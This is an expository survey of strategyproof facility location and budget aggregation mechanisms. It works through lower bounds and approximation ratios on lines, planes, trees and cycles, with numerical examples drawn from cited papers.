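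Walsh also argues that no rule for two facilities in the plane is anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategyproof when there are at least five agents. In the proof, Walsh places one or two agents far away, so that an even number remain in a small area. The distant agents get one facility, which leaves a one-facility problem for the others, where the theorem by Peters and colleagues applies.

This proof has a gap, because Pareto efficiency does not guarantee a facility for the distant agents. Suppose two agents are at (0, 0), two are at (1, 1) and one is at (100, 100). Building at (0, 0) and (1, 1) is Pareto efficient, since moving either facility would harm the agents who live there. We can ensure that a facility serves the distant agent by also requiring a bounded approximation ratio and placing that agent far enough away. Even then, the proof works only if the theorem by Peters and colleagues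 holds within a small area, which Walsh asserts but does not separately prove.

Lotteries avoid the unbounded ratios. Ma and Peng proved that their mixture of the Proportional and Global Pair mechanisms is strategyproof in Euclidean space of any dimension, and that its ratio for total distance is 11/3, the same as on a line. Both mechanisms choose whole reported locations, while percentile rules combine coordinates from different agents.

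### Dividing a budget

When the coordinates are shares of a budget, the medians may not add up to 1, as in the first example. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem with *moving phantoms*. For n voters, the rule adds n + 1 phantoms to the reports for each project. The phantoms start at 0 and rise on a schedule the designer sets in advance. The medians rise with them, and the rule stops when the medians add up to 1.

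In one version, which Freeman and colleagues call independent markets, the phantoms are at 0, t, 2t, …, nt, and t increases from 0. In the first example, each project receives the reports 0, 0 and 1, and the phantoms are at 0, t, 2t and 3t. The median of these seven numbers is t, so the rule stops at t = 1/3 and gives each project a third of the budget.

Freeman and colleagues also give a less symmetric example, in which three voters propose (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). The ordinary medians are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.1. The table shows the medians for three positions of the phantoms.

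| Phantoms | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The rule stops at the second position and adopts (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

Freeman and colleagues proved that voters who care about Manhattan distance can't gain by lying, even though their votes influence where the phantoms stop. Suppose first that the phantoms stay where they were when a voter lies. Any median that the lie changes then moves away from the liar's true wish, as under any rule with fixed phantoms. If these changes add up to Y in absolute value, the outcome ends up Y farther from that wish. The phantoms then move to make the medians add up to 1 again. They all move in the same direction, so the medians move by at most Y in total and can bring the outcome at most Y closer to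 what the liar wants.

For instance, the first voter wants (0, 0.5, 0.5), so their distance from the honest outcome is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8. Suppose this voter reports (0, 0, 1) to get more money for project 3. With the phantoms held in place, project 2 falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which raises the distance to 1. The phantoms then rise until the outcome is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Projects 2 and 3 each move 0.05 closer to what the voter wants, but project 1 moves 0.1 further away, so the distance remains 1.

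The proof does not work for Euclidean distance. Suppose two voters divide 10 million among three projects and want (2, 6, 2) and (0, 5, 5). The independent markets mechanism gives (2, 5, 3), at a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the first voter's preferred division. If that voter reports (3, 5, 2) instead, the outcome becomes (2.5, 5, 2.5), at a distance of 1.22. The Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases.

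Moving phantoms restore the budget balance but don't always give a Pareto efficient outcome. If two voters want (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2, 0), independent markets gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although both prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Freeman and colleagues proved that only one moving-phantom rule is Pareto efficient. It raises each phantom from 0 to 1 before starting the next, and it minimizes the total Manhattan distance between the outcome and the votes. But if 100 voters want the whole budget to go to one project and 99 want it all to go to another, this rule gives everything to the first project.

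Independent markets would divide that budget in the ratio 100 to 99. This rule is *proportional*, meaning that when each voter wants the whole budget spent on a single project, every project gets a share equal to its share of the voters. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Brandt and colleagues that no rule is strategyproof, Pareto efficient and proportional.

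Using rules other than moving phantoms doesn't seem to help with fairness. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) presents some that are strategyproof and continuous and that treat all voters and all projects alike. But it also proves that the known limits on how close moving-phantom rules can come to a fair division apply to every rule with these properties.

Cembrano and colleagues calculated how much total satisfaction can be lost by requiring a rule to be proportional. They measure a voter's satisfaction by how much of the budget goes where the voter wants it. For n voters, the highest possible total satisfaction can be n/(2√n − 1) times what a proportional rule achieves. Suppose three of nine voters want to spend everything on a park, and the other six each want to spend everything on a different project of their own. A proportional rule gives the park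 1/3 and each of the other projects 1/9, for a total satisfaction of 3 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/9 = 5/3. Spending everything on the park would give 3, which is 9/5 times as much. Cembrano and colleagues designed a proportional moving-phantom rule for which the ratio is never higher than n/(2√n − 1). It raises the phantoms one at a time, like the Pareto efficient rule, but stops them at evenly spaced levels instead of letting each rise to 1.

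## Do lower bounds proved on a line hold in other spaces?

Researchers often justify studying the line first by saying that richer spaces inherit its lower bounds. Walsh gives this reason in the paper on equitable mechanisms. Alon, Feldman and colleagues (2009), in *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks*, apply the deterministic bound of 2 for maximum cost to every network because any edge is locally a line. Similarly, a rule for the plane must also work when all the agents are on one line, so it seems that it can't do better than a rule for the line.

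A lower bound for the line covers only rules that place the facility on the line, but a rule for the plane may place it elsewhere even when every agent is on the line. To apply the bound, we would have to turn the plane's rule into a rule for the line, for example by moving the facility to the nearest point on the line. This never moves the facility further from an agent on the line, so the approximation ratio can't get worse, but the new rule may not be strategyproof.

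For example, the radio-mast rule by Gomes and colleagues has a ratio of √2, which is lower than both of the line's bounds, 2 for deterministic rules and 3/2 for lotteries. Moving the mast to the nearest point of the road gives the midpoint rule. Agents can manipulate that rule because exaggerating no longer pushes the mast further off the road.

We therefore have to check whether each bound's proof still works in the new space. In the paper on Euclidean and Manhattan space, Walsh urges caution about carrying arguments over from the line, but takes the deterministic bound of 2 for the plane directly from the line. The bound is correct for the plane, but it needs a separate proof.

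### The deterministic bound

The bound of 2 holds in any space where every two points have a midpoint and agents can live anywhere the facility can go. The proof adapts the two-profile argument for the line. Suppose a deterministic strategyproof rule had a ratio below 2. If the agents occupy exactly two points, building at either point has twice the maximum cost of building at the midpoint, so the rule can't build at either. With one agent at b and all the others at a, it must therefore build at some other point y. If the agent who reported b is really at y, an honest report can't bring the facility there but a report of b does, so the agent gains by lying and the rule isn't strategyproof.

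The agent gains by lying, so the rule is not strategyproof. The proof works whether or not y lies between a and b, so it holds in Euclidean and Manhattan space in any number of dimensions and on every road network. A dictatorship has a ratio of at most 2 in all these spaces, so 2 is the best ratio a deterministic strategyproof mechanism can achieve.

This bound doesn't apply to the mast because the proof requires an agent at y, and nobody lives off the road. The bound can also fail in a space without midpoints. Suppose the agents and the facility can only be in three towns, each 10 km from the other two. Whenever the agents disagree, someone is 10 km from the facility no matter which town it is in. A dictatorship therefore always achieves the lowest possible maximum cost, so its ratio is 1.

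On networks, the argument that any edge is locally a line also works for deterministic rules. Suppose two agents live 1 km apart in the middle of a long road. A rule with a ratio below 2 must choose a site less than 1 km from both, and all such sites are on the road between them. In the plane, the sites less than 1 km from both agents form a lens-shaped area that extends almost 0.87 km to each side of the road, so a ratio below 2 doesn't confine the rule to the road.

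### The bound for lotteries

The proof of the 3/2 bound by Procaccia and Tennenholtz has three steps, and the first two rely only on the triangle inequality and strategyproofness. If two agents are a distance D apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them has an expected distance of at least D/2 from the facility. Strategyproofness then implies that this agent's true location is still at an expected distance of at least D/2 from the facility if the agent reports a point another D further from the other agent.

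This agent's true location is then the midpoint between the two reports, which are 2D apart. The last step uses the formula

maximum cost = half the distance between the agents + the facility's distance from their midpoint.

The expected maximum cost is therefore at least D + D/2, while the lowest possible is D. This proof extends the bound to another space only if the formula also holds there.

The formula holds on every tree. Wherever the facility is, its path to at least one of the two agents passes through their midpoint, so that agent's distance from the facility is the facility's distance from the midpoint plus half the distance between the agents. By the triangle inequality, the other agent is no farther away. The lower bound of 3/2 therefore holds on trees, even though a rule for a tree can place the facility on a branch off the path between the agents.

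The formula also holds for Manhattan distance if the two agents live on the same street, because moving the facility away from the street adds the same amount to both agents' distances and to the distance from their midpoint. Under Manhattan distance, the radio-mast rule would have a ratio of 2 instead of √2.

On a circle, the formula fails only for sites on the far side. Suppose a ring road is 100 km long and two agents report locations 100 m apart. A facility opposite their midpoint is 50 km from the midpoint but only 49.95 km from each agent. The formula overstates the maximum cost by 100 m there, by less at other sites within 50 m of that point, and not at all elsewhere.

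A lottery with a ratio below 3/2 must have an expected maximum cost below 75 m here, so the probability that it builds near the opposite point is at most about 0.0015. The formula's expected error is then at most about 0.15 m, or 0.3% of the lowest possible maximum cost of 50 m, so the ratio is at least 1.497. The bound approaches 3/2 as the distance between the agents shrinks. The same argument works on a short stretch of road in any network. Alon and colleagues found a strategyproof lottery that achieves 3/2 on a circle.

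In the plane, the formula fails even for sites close to the agents. If two agents are 2 km apart and the facility is 1 km to the side of their midpoint, each agent is 1.41 km from it, not 2 km. In general, if the agents are 2D apart and the facility is a distance r from their midpoint, the maximum cost is at least √(D² + r²). The expected value of r is at least D/2. Because √(D² + r²) is a convex function of r, its expected value is at least its value at the average r. The expected maximum cost is therefore at least

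√(D² + D²/4) = (√5/2) × D.

So in the plane, the same proof gives a bound of only √5/2, or about 1.118, which Balkanski and colleagues published in 2024.

### Two agents in the plane

Balkanski and colleagues conjectured that a rule for two agents in the plane should place the facility on the line through them, in which case the bound of 3/2 would apply. Gomes and colleagues and Nguyễn and colleagues independently disproved this with a strategyproof lottery that has a ratio of √2.

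If the agents report (0, 0) and (10, 0), the lottery selects the site (5, 5) or (5, −5), each with probability 1/2. The two reports and the two possible sites are the corners of a square. Each agent is about 7.07 from both sites, while the lowest possible maximum cost is 5.

Suppose the agent at (10, 0) reports (10, 10) instead. The facility is then equally likely to be at (10, 0), the agent's own location, or at (0, 10), which is 14.14 away. The agent's average distance is still 7.07.

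No other lie does better either. Whatever the agent reports, a quarter turn around (0, 0) takes the first site to the second and the agent's true location, (10, 0), to (0, 10). The agent's distance to the first site therefore equals the distance from (0, 10) to the second. This means the agent's distances to the two sites add up to the length of a route from (10, 0) to (0, 10) via the second site. That length is at least 14.14, so the average is at least 7.07.

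The circle whose diameter joins the two agents helps to explain why building off the line is useful. Suppose a rule scales with the reports, so that if one agent slightly exaggerates its distance from the other, every possible site moves away from the other agent in proportion. Sites inside the circle then get closer to the liar's true location, and sites outside it get further away. Sites on the circle stay almost the same distance from the liar, except for a site at the liar's true location.

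The circle whose diameter is the segment between the two agents meets the line only at the agents' own locations. On the line, a deterministic strategyproof rule can do no better than to build at one of these locations, which gives a ratio of 2. A randomized rule can sometimes build at the midpoint, but it must also sometimes build at the agents' locations to offset the incentive to lie that the midpoint creates. In the plane, a rule can build at a point on the circle that is equally far from both agents, which gives a ratio of √2.

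Nguyễn and colleagues proved that √2 is the best ratio for two agents if the rule moves, turns and scales with the reports. Their proof adjusts the maximum cost of each site, adding a penalty if the site rewards slight exaggeration and subtracting a credit if the site punishes it. The adjusted cost is never below 1/√2 times the distance between the agents. Under a strategyproof lottery, the average penalty can't exceed the average credit, so the expected maximum cost can't be below this value either.

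### Larger groups in the plane

With many agents, another formula can replace the one that fails for two agents in the plane. If agents live all around a circle of radius R, then wherever the facility is, some agent lives almost directly across the centre from it. The maximum cost is therefore about R plus the facility's distance from the centre.

Gomes and colleagues used such a ring to prove a bound of 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577, for large groups:

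1. A third of the agents are at each corner of an equilateral triangle whose corners are 1 from its centre. The distances from any site to the three corners add up to at least 3, so at least one corner, A, has an expected distance of at least 1 from the facility.
2. The agents at A instead report points spread evenly around a circle centred on A. The circle passes through the other two corners and has a radius of √3.

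If the agents at A change their reports one at a time, no change can reduce the facility's expected distance from A, because each of these agents is truly at A. That distance therefore remains at least 1. The expected maximum cost is then at least about √3 + 1, while a facility at A would have a maximum cost of √3.

Nguyễn and colleagues raised the bound to about 1.605 by adding a step at the beginning. Half of the agents start at each of two points 1 apart. The facility's expected distance from at least one of these points is at least 1/2. The agents at that point then move to two new points, which form an equilateral triangle with the other starting point, centred on the point they left. The facility's expected distance from the centre is still at least 1/2, so its distances to the corners add up to more than before. Some corner now has an expected distance of at least 1.049 from the facility,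 and the ring completes the proof. Barak and Talgam-Cohen independently found the same bound.

The best lotteries known are far from these bounds. Nguyễn and colleagues proposed building at each report with probability 1/(n + 2), and otherwise at the centre of the smallest axis-parallel rectangle containing all the reports. An agent who misreports by a distance d moves this centre by at most d/2. The centre has twice the probability of the agent's own report, so the agent's expected gain from moving the centre is at most the expected loss from misreporting. The ratio is at most 2 − (3 − √2)/(n + 2). For three agents, the older lottery that mixes the average report with a random agent's report is slightly better, with a ratio of 2 − 1/n.

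| Agents in the plane | Lower bound for lotteries | Ratio of a known lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.118 | 1.414 |
| 3 | 1.277 | 1.667 |
| 9 | 1.382 | 1.856 |
| 15 | 1.506 | 1.907 |
| Very many | 1.605 | 2 |

With 15 or more agents, the line's lower bound of 3/2 therefore also holds in the plane, though for a different reason. With 3 to 14 agents, the bounds in the table do not rule out a lottery with a ratio below 3/2.

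If the rule must move, turn and scale with the reports, the bound of √2 applies to groups of every size. If a rule for three agents had a lower ratio, two agents could use it by counting one agent's report twice. That agent still couldn't gain by lying, for the same reason as the agents at A, so this would be a strategyproof rule for two agents with a ratio below √2, which the two-agent bound rules out.

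### Trees with many branches

Even where the line's lower bound holds, the best possible ratio may be much higher. The bound of 3/2 holds on every tree, but Alon and colleagues proved that on some trees no strategyproof lottery can improve on 2 by the same fixed amount for groups of every size.

The tree starts with a road of length 1 between two junctions, L and R. L and R each have m more roads of length 1, which lead to new junctions. Each new junction has m roads of length 2 leading to the next level, and the road length doubles at every level after that.

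Half of the agents start at L and half at R. The facility's expected distance from at least one of these junctions, say L, is at least 1/2. The agents at L then move in equal groups to the m new junctions next to L. As in the plane, the facility's expected distance from L can't fall.

The facility can be on the way from L to at most one of these m junctions. The path from the facility to any of the others passes through L, so its length is 1 plus the facility's distance from L. If m is large, the average expected distance from the facility to the m junctions is therefore almost 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 or more, and at least one junction has an expected distance that large. The agents at that junction then move to the m junctions beyond it, each 2 away. At least one of these has an expected distance from the facility of almost 2 + 3/2 = 7/2 or more.

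The lowest possible maximum cost grows more slowly. After the second step, every agent is at distance exactly 2 from the junction that the last group left. The agents who just moved are connected to it by one road of length 2, and everyone else by two roads of length 1. The table shows the limits of the bounds as m grows.

| Steps | Expected distance of some group | Lowest possible maximum cost | Ratio |
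|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7/2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 15/2 | 4 | 1.875 |

After k steps, the ratio is at least 2 − 1/2ᵏ − 4/m. The construction needs many agents because each step divides a group into m smaller ones. With m = 20, two steps need 800 agents and give a bound of 1.65. For n agents, the best choice of k and m gives a bound that falls short of 2 by an amount of order 1/2^√(log n).

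This construction doesn't work on a line because only two directions lead away from any point. If half of a group is 1 unit to the left of a point and half is 1 unit to the right, a facility anywhere between them is 1 unit away on average.

Hastings and Ivkov used a similar construction, with perpendicular directions in place of the branches, to show that lotteries offer almost no advantage over deterministic rules in high-dimensional Euclidean space. In the simplest version, each step splits a group among many points at distance 1, in directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. The facility can't be close to many of these points at once, so by Pythagoras' theorem, some group has an expected distance of about √T from the facility after T steps. But a site halfway between this group and the starting point is about √T/2 from the agents furthest from it, so the ratio approaches 2.

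### Two facilities on a star

A theorem about the line can also serve as a step in a proof about another space. On a line, the two-extremes rule has a bounded ratio for two facilities. Fotakis and Tzamos used their description of the rules with bounded ratios on a line to prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule for two facilities has a bounded ratio on a star, where three long roads meet at a junction. Three agents are enough for the proof.

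Any two roads of the star form a line. By the theorem, a strategyproof rule with a bounded ratio for three agents on a line builds at the two outermost reports, except possibly when one particular agent, the partial dictator, is in the middle. The rule may then build a facility at that agent's report.

Fotakis and Tzamos first had to show that the third road doesn't help the rule when all the agents are on the other two. Suppose one agent is far away and has its own facility, while the other two share a facility on the third road, 3 km from the junction. If one of those two moved onto the third road, 1 km from the junction, the facility would stay where it is, because that agent already couldn't get a facility any closer and would have moved straight towards this one.

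The other agent who shares the facility must now pass this point to reach it. If that agent also reported being there, there would be only two reported locations, and a rule with a bounded ratio must build at both. The lie would shorten the agent's journey by 2 km, so the rule would not be strategyproof. With some further cases, this proves that a facility shared by two agents is always on the path between them, and that the theorem for the line applies to any two roads of the star.

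We can number the agents so that agent 2 is not the partial dictator for roads 1 and 3, and agent 3 is not the partial dictator for roads 1 and 2. Suppose agent 1 is far out on road 1, agent 2 is 1 km along road 2, and agent 3 is 1 km along road 3. Agent 1 is so far away that it must have its own facility, and the other two share a facility somewhere on the path between them.

If the shared facility is on road 2 or at the junction, we move agent 2 to the junction. A strategyproof rule with a bounded ratio must then build at the junction. But all three agents are now on the line formed by roads 1 and 3, with agent 2 in the middle. Agent 2 is not the partial dictator for this line, so the rule must build at the two outermost reports, those of agents 1 and 3, which contradicts building at the junction. If the shared facility is on road 3, moving agent 3 to the junction leads to the same contradiction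 on roads 1 and 2.

The result extends to larger groups if several agents share each location. It doesn't cover randomized mechanisms, and Fotakis and Tzamos note that one of these, the Proportional mechanism, has a ratio of 4 for two facilities in any metric space. The result also doesn't automatically cover every space that contains a star. For example, two perpendicular streets form a star with four branches under Manhattan distance, but a mechanism for the whole plane could also place facilities at points on neither street.

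## What happens to the line's rules on trees and cycles?

With two facilities, no deterministic strategyproof rule has a bounded approximation ratio on a star, which is a simple tree. With one facility and total cost as the measure, no tree is harder than a line. A single cycle in the network makes the problem much harder.

### The median of a tree

Alon and colleagues describe a method, which they regard as folklore, for finding the median of a tree. The planner starts at a fixed point, the root, and walks along the tree. Whenever one branch ahead holds more than half of the agents, the planner walks into it. When no branch does, the planner stops and builds there.

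Suppose three roads, A, B and C, meet at a junction. Three agents live on road A, at 2, 5 and 6 km from the junction, one lives 3 km along road B, and one lives 4 km along road C. Three of the five agents are on road A, so a planner who starts at the junction walks up that road. At 2 km, only two agents are still ahead, so the facility goes there. The total distance is 0 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 18 km, compared with 20 km at the junction.

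As on a line, no other site has a lower total distance to the agents, because moving the facility in any direction brings it closer to at most half of them.

The agent on road B would like the facility closer to the junction, but it can't reduce the number of agents on road A because it isn't one of them. Reporting another point on road B or C changes nothing, and reporting a point 6 km up road A moves the facility further away, from 2 km to 5 km up that road.

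In general, an agent already counts towards the branch it is in, so a lie can only move the facility into a different branch. On a tree, this takes the facility further from the agent, because the only way back is through the facility's original location. Coalitions face the same obstacle. To move the facility into a branch, some member outside that branch must report a location inside it, and that member ends up further from the facility.

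If the number of agents is even, several points may have the lowest total, and the walk stops at the one nearest the root, so the root acts as a phantom. A planner can also put phantoms anywhere else on the tree and take the median of the reports and phantoms together, as on a line. For example, the earlier prediction-based rule for trees is the tree median with n − 1 phantoms at the predicted location.

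### A rule for every path

Schummer and Vohra (2002), in *Strategy-Proof Location on a Network*, described every deterministic, strategyproof and *onto* rule on a tree for agents who care about distance. A rule is onto if every point of the tree is the outcome for some profile. Every rule with a finite approximation ratio is onto.

The path between any two dead ends of a tree is a line. If all the agents live on this path, the rule must be one of Moulin's generalized medians, with a threshold for every coalition. If some agents live elsewhere, we replace each agent's location with the nearest point on the path before applying the path's rule. The facility goes at the only point that is the outcome on every such path containing it.

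In the example, the agent on road C counts as living at the junction on the path from the end of road A to the end of road B. The median on this path is the point 2 km up road A, and the path from A to C gives the same point. The path from B to C gives the junction, but this result doesn't matter because the path doesn't pass through the chosen site.

The planner can't choose the rules for different paths independently. Suppose the three roads are each 10 km long and there are two agents. On each path, an anonymous rule places the facility at the median of the two reports and one phantom, the point where the facility goes when the agents are at opposite ends. Suppose the phantom for the path from A to B is on road A, 4 km from the junction, but the phantom for the path from A to C is at the junction. If one agent lives at the end of A and the other at the end of B, the facility is 14 km from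 the second agent. By claiming to live at the end of C, this agent can move the facility to the junction, which is 10 km away.

*Consistency* excludes such combinations. If two paths share a stretch of road, each coalition's thresholds for the two paths must be at the same point on that stretch, or beyond the same end of it. In the example, the phantom for the path from A to C must therefore also be 4 km up road A. The phantom for the path from B to C must be at the junction, because a phantom on road B or C would have to appear on a path from A as well. The resulting rule is the tree median with a single phantom, 4 km up road A.

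The usual reason for studying the line first therefore holds for this problem. Moulin's formula gives the rule for each path, and the only new task is to make these rules match across paths.

Filimonov and Meir (2021), in *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms on Discrete Trees*, described the same rules in another way. They proved that an onto rule on a tree is strategyproof if and only if, whenever one agent changes its report, the facility either stays put or moves along part of the route from the agent's old report to its new one, in that direction. If the agent 5 km up road A claims to live on road B, for example, the facility moves from 2 km up road A to the junction, which is part of that route. A lie that moves the facility therefore increases the liar's distance from it by the full distance it moves. Feldman and Wilf's boomerang mechanisms are based on this property. Chan and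 colleagues note that Feldman and Wilf's lotteries on trees include both the median and the random choice of one agent's report.

### Trees with a limited number of sites

The description changes slightly if agents and facilities can only be at certain points, such as the stops of a bus network. In Filimonov and Meir's five-stop example, P, Q and R are each one stop from a hub, and S is one stop beyond R. When one agent is at P and the other is at R, the rule places the facility at Q. If the agent at R moves to S, the facility moves to P, although neither Q nor P is between R and S.

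The second agent can't gain from this, because P and Q are both two stops from R and three stops from S. But if the agent at R preferred P to Q, it could get P by falsely reporting S. Filimonov and Meir point out that the rule is therefore not strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences. It isn't Pareto efficient either, because the hub is only one stop from both P and R.

They then described all the onto, strategyproof rules on discrete trees for agents who care only about distance. Under these rules, when an agent's move shifts the facility significantly, the facility's route is almost contained in the agent's route, and both move in the same direction where the routes overlap. A planner who wants to minimize total cost doesn't need the extra rules, because the tree median still does so and is still strategyproof.

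### What one cycle changes

A daily task, such as a file backup, has to run at some time on a 24-hour clock, an example Alon and colleagues take from Schummer and Vohra. The distance between two times is the number of hours between them the shorter way round the clock, so it is never more than 12. Someone who would like the backup to run at 23:59 is therefore indifferent between 23:57 and 00:01.

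*Strategyproof Facility Location for Five Agents on a Circle using PCD* (2025) describes the circle as essentially the simplest space in which rules based on the median fail. The argument for the tree median relied on the other branches leading away from an agent for good. This does not hold on a circle. On a 24-hour clock, for example, later times get farther from an agent at 09:00 only until 21:00, and then get closer again.

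Suppose three colleagues want the backup at 00:00, 10:00 and 21:00, and the rule picks the reported time with the lowest total distance to the others. The table shows the totals in hours if the third colleague honestly reports 21:00 and if they report 19:00 instead.

| Time of the backup | Total with honest reports | Total if the third reports 19:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | 13 | 15 |
| 10:00 | 21 | 19 |
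| The third colleague's report | 14 | 14 |

If everyone reports honestly, the backup runs at 00:00, three hours from the third colleague's peak. If the third colleague lies, it runs at 19:00, only two hours away. Moving the report two hours further from 00:00 also brings it two hours closer to 10:00 around the other side of the circle, so the total distance from the reported time stays the same while the total from 00:00 rises.

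Schummer and Vohra proved that if a network contains a cycle, every deterministic rule that is strategyproof and onto has a *cycle dictator*. Whenever all the agents are on the cycle, the rule places the facility at the location this agent reports, whatever the others report.

Away from the cycle, other agents may have some influence. *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (Rogowski and Dziubiński, 2026) restates the theorem for general networks. If the dictator lives in the smallest connected part of the network that contains every cycle, the facility goes to the dictator's location. If the dictator lives on a side road off this part, the facility must be somewhere between the dictator's location and the junction where the side road begins.

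For example, suppose a dead-end lane leads off a ring road and the dictator lives 3 km up the lane. The rule can treat everyone who lives elsewhere as living at the junction, and then build at the dictator's location or at the median of all the agents, whichever is closer to the junction. If the other 99 agents live on the far side of the ring, the facility is built at the junction, and they cannot pull it any closer to them.

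Restricting the backup to fixed times, such as whole hours or minutes, changes the result little if there are enough of those times. Dokow and colleagues showed in 2012 that onto, strategyproof rules on sufficiently large discrete cycles are nearly dictatorial.

### The loss in total cost

A dictator's choice can make the total distance much larger than the minimum. Suppose ten colleagues have to agree on a time, and the dictator wants 03:00 while the other nine want 09:00. The rule picks 03:00, so the total distance is 9 × 6 = 54 hours, compared with only 6 hours at 09:00. With n agents, the same example gives a ratio of n − 1. Rules that are not onto have no finite ratio. So on any network with a cycle, no deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio below n − 1 for total distance.

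A dictatorship never does worse than this. Let y be the best site, let OPT be the total distance from it, and let D be the dictator's distance from it. Each of the other n − 1 agents can reach the dictator's location by way of y, so the total distance is at most

(n − 1)D + (OPT − D) = OPT + (n − 2)D.

Since D is at most OPT, this is at most (n − 1) × OPT.

Adding one road can therefore make the best deterministic ratio much worse. On a road that follows three-quarters of a lake's shore, the median has a ratio of 1 for any number of agents. If the road circles the whole lake, the best deterministic ratio for 100 agents is 99.

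### Random dictatorship

*Random dictatorship*, the strategyproof rule that builds at the report of an agent drawn at random, avoids most of this loss in large groups. Alon and colleagues proved that it has a ratio of 2 − 2/n for total cost on every network, and in fact in every metric space. The proof uses the bound on a dictator's cost. If the draw selects agent i, whose distance from the best site is Dᵢ, the total is at most OPT + (n − 2)Dᵢ. The average of Dᵢ over all agents is OPT/n, so the expected total is at most

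OPT + (n − 2) × OPT/n = (2 − 2/n) × OPT.

With one colleague at 03:00 and nine at 09:00, the total is 54 hours with probability 1/10 and 6 hours otherwise. The expected total is 10.8 hours, 1.8 times the lowest possible total, so the bound is exact.

Random dictatorship is better protected against coalitions on a circle than on most trees. Suppose three agents live at the ends of three roads, each 1 km long, that meet at a junction. If they report honestly, each one's expected distance from the facility is (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4/3 km. If all three report the junction, the facility is certain to be there, 1 km from each of them. Agents can collude this way on any network with a junction of three or more roads.

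On a circle, Alon and colleagues proved that no coalition can make all its members better off by lying. If two members are directly opposite each other, their distances from the facility always add up to half the circumference, so a lie can't reduce the expected distance of both. For other coalitions, they showed that there is a pair of members who are nearly opposite each other and do not both gain.

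### Better lotteries on a circle

A strategyproof lottery on a circle can keep its ratio for total cost a fixed amount below 2 as the group grows, contrary to a 2009 conjecture by Alon and colleagues. The first step towards such lotteries concerned groups of three.

Meir (2019), in *Strategyproof Facility Location for Three Agents on a Circle*, proposed placing the facility at each agent's reported location with probability proportional to the distance between the other two reports. This lottery is strategyproof in any metric space, and the agents' expected total distance to the facility is never higher than under random dictatorship. For the circle, Meir also studied a version that replaces the distance between the other two agents with the length of the arc between them that doesn't contain the agent in question.

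For colleagues who want 00:00, 10:00 and 21:00, the opposite arcs are 11, 3 and 10 hours long. The lottery therefore picks the three times with probabilities 11/24, 3/24 and 10/24. The expected total is

(11 × 13 + 3 × 21 + 10 × 14)/24 ≈ 14.4 hours,

compared with 16 hours under random dictatorship and 13 hours at the best time.

The third colleague can't gain by reporting 22:00 instead of 21:00. The probability that the backup is at this colleague's reported time depends only on where the other two are, so it stays at 10/24. The lie shifts a probability of 1/24 from 10:00, which is 11 hours from 21:00, to 00:00, which is 3 hours away. This reduces the average distance from 21:00 by 8/24 of an hour. But with probability 10/24, the backup is at 22:00 instead of 21:00, which increases the average distance by 10/24 of an hour.

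The triangle inequality explains why this kind of lie doesn't benefit an agent. For each hour an agent moves its report, it gains at most 1/24 of the distance between the other two agents and loses 1/24 of the length of the arc between them, which is at least as long as that distance.

This lottery has a ratio of 5/4. The worst case has colleagues at 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00. The lottery picks 12:00 with probability 1/2 and each of the other times with probability 1/4. The total is 12 hours at 12:00 and 18 hours at the other two, so the expected total is 15 hours. Random dictatorship would give 16 hours, a ratio of 4/3.

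Meir also claimed a ratio of 7/6 for a modified version of the lottery. Rogowski and Dziubiński found a counterexample showing that this version isn't strategyproof and that its ratio exceeds 7/6, so 5/4 was the best valid result for three agents at the time.

The arc lottery extends to any odd number of agents. With n = 2k + 1 agents, the arc opposite an agent lies between the kth and (k + 1)st reports clockwise from that agent. If all the agents are on a short stretch of the circle, the arc opposite the middle agent covers almost the whole circle, so the lottery nearly always picks the median.

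Rogowski and Dziubiński combined this lottery with random dictatorship in *Improved Approximation Ratio for Strategyproof Facility Location on a Cycle* (2025). They proved that the mixture has a ratio of at most 7/4 for every odd number of agents, which refuted the conjecture in those cases. For nine or more agents, 7/4 is lower than the ratio of random dictatorship. The proof was difficult mainly because distances on a circle do not keep growing as we move away from a point, so they cut the circle at a chosen point and analysed it as a line segment. Their computations suggested that the true ratio of the mixture might be 3/2.

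In September 2026, Hau Chan, Jianan Lin and Chenhao Wang established a ratio of 3/2 on a circle for every group of three or more agents. This is lower than random dictatorship's ratio for groups of five or more. For 100 agents on a ring road, a lottery can therefore guarantee an expected total of at most 1.5 times the minimum, while the best deterministic rule can only guarantee 99 times.

### Computer search for three agents

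Rogowski and Dziubiński (2026) showed that the best possible ratio for three agents on a circle is between 1.0591 and 1.10747. The two bounds required different methods, because proving the lower bound means showing that no strategyproof lottery can beat it, while proving the upper bound takes only one strategyproof lottery that achieves it.

The proof of the lower bound reduces the circle to finitely many points, as if we allowed only whole hours on the clock. Suppose a lottery for the full clock puts the backup at 14:20. We can replace this outcome with a draw between 14:00, with probability 2/3, and 15:00, with probability 1/3. For a colleague at 09:00, the distance was 5 hours 20 minutes, and the expected distance is now 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 6 hours, which is also 5 hours 20 minutes.

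This works for every colleague whose peak is a whole hour, because the time directly opposite such a peak is also a whole hour. The distance from the peak therefore either rises or falls steadily between two neighbouring hours. With 25 equally spaced points instead of 24, the point opposite each peak would lie between two allowed points, and the replacement would change some distances.

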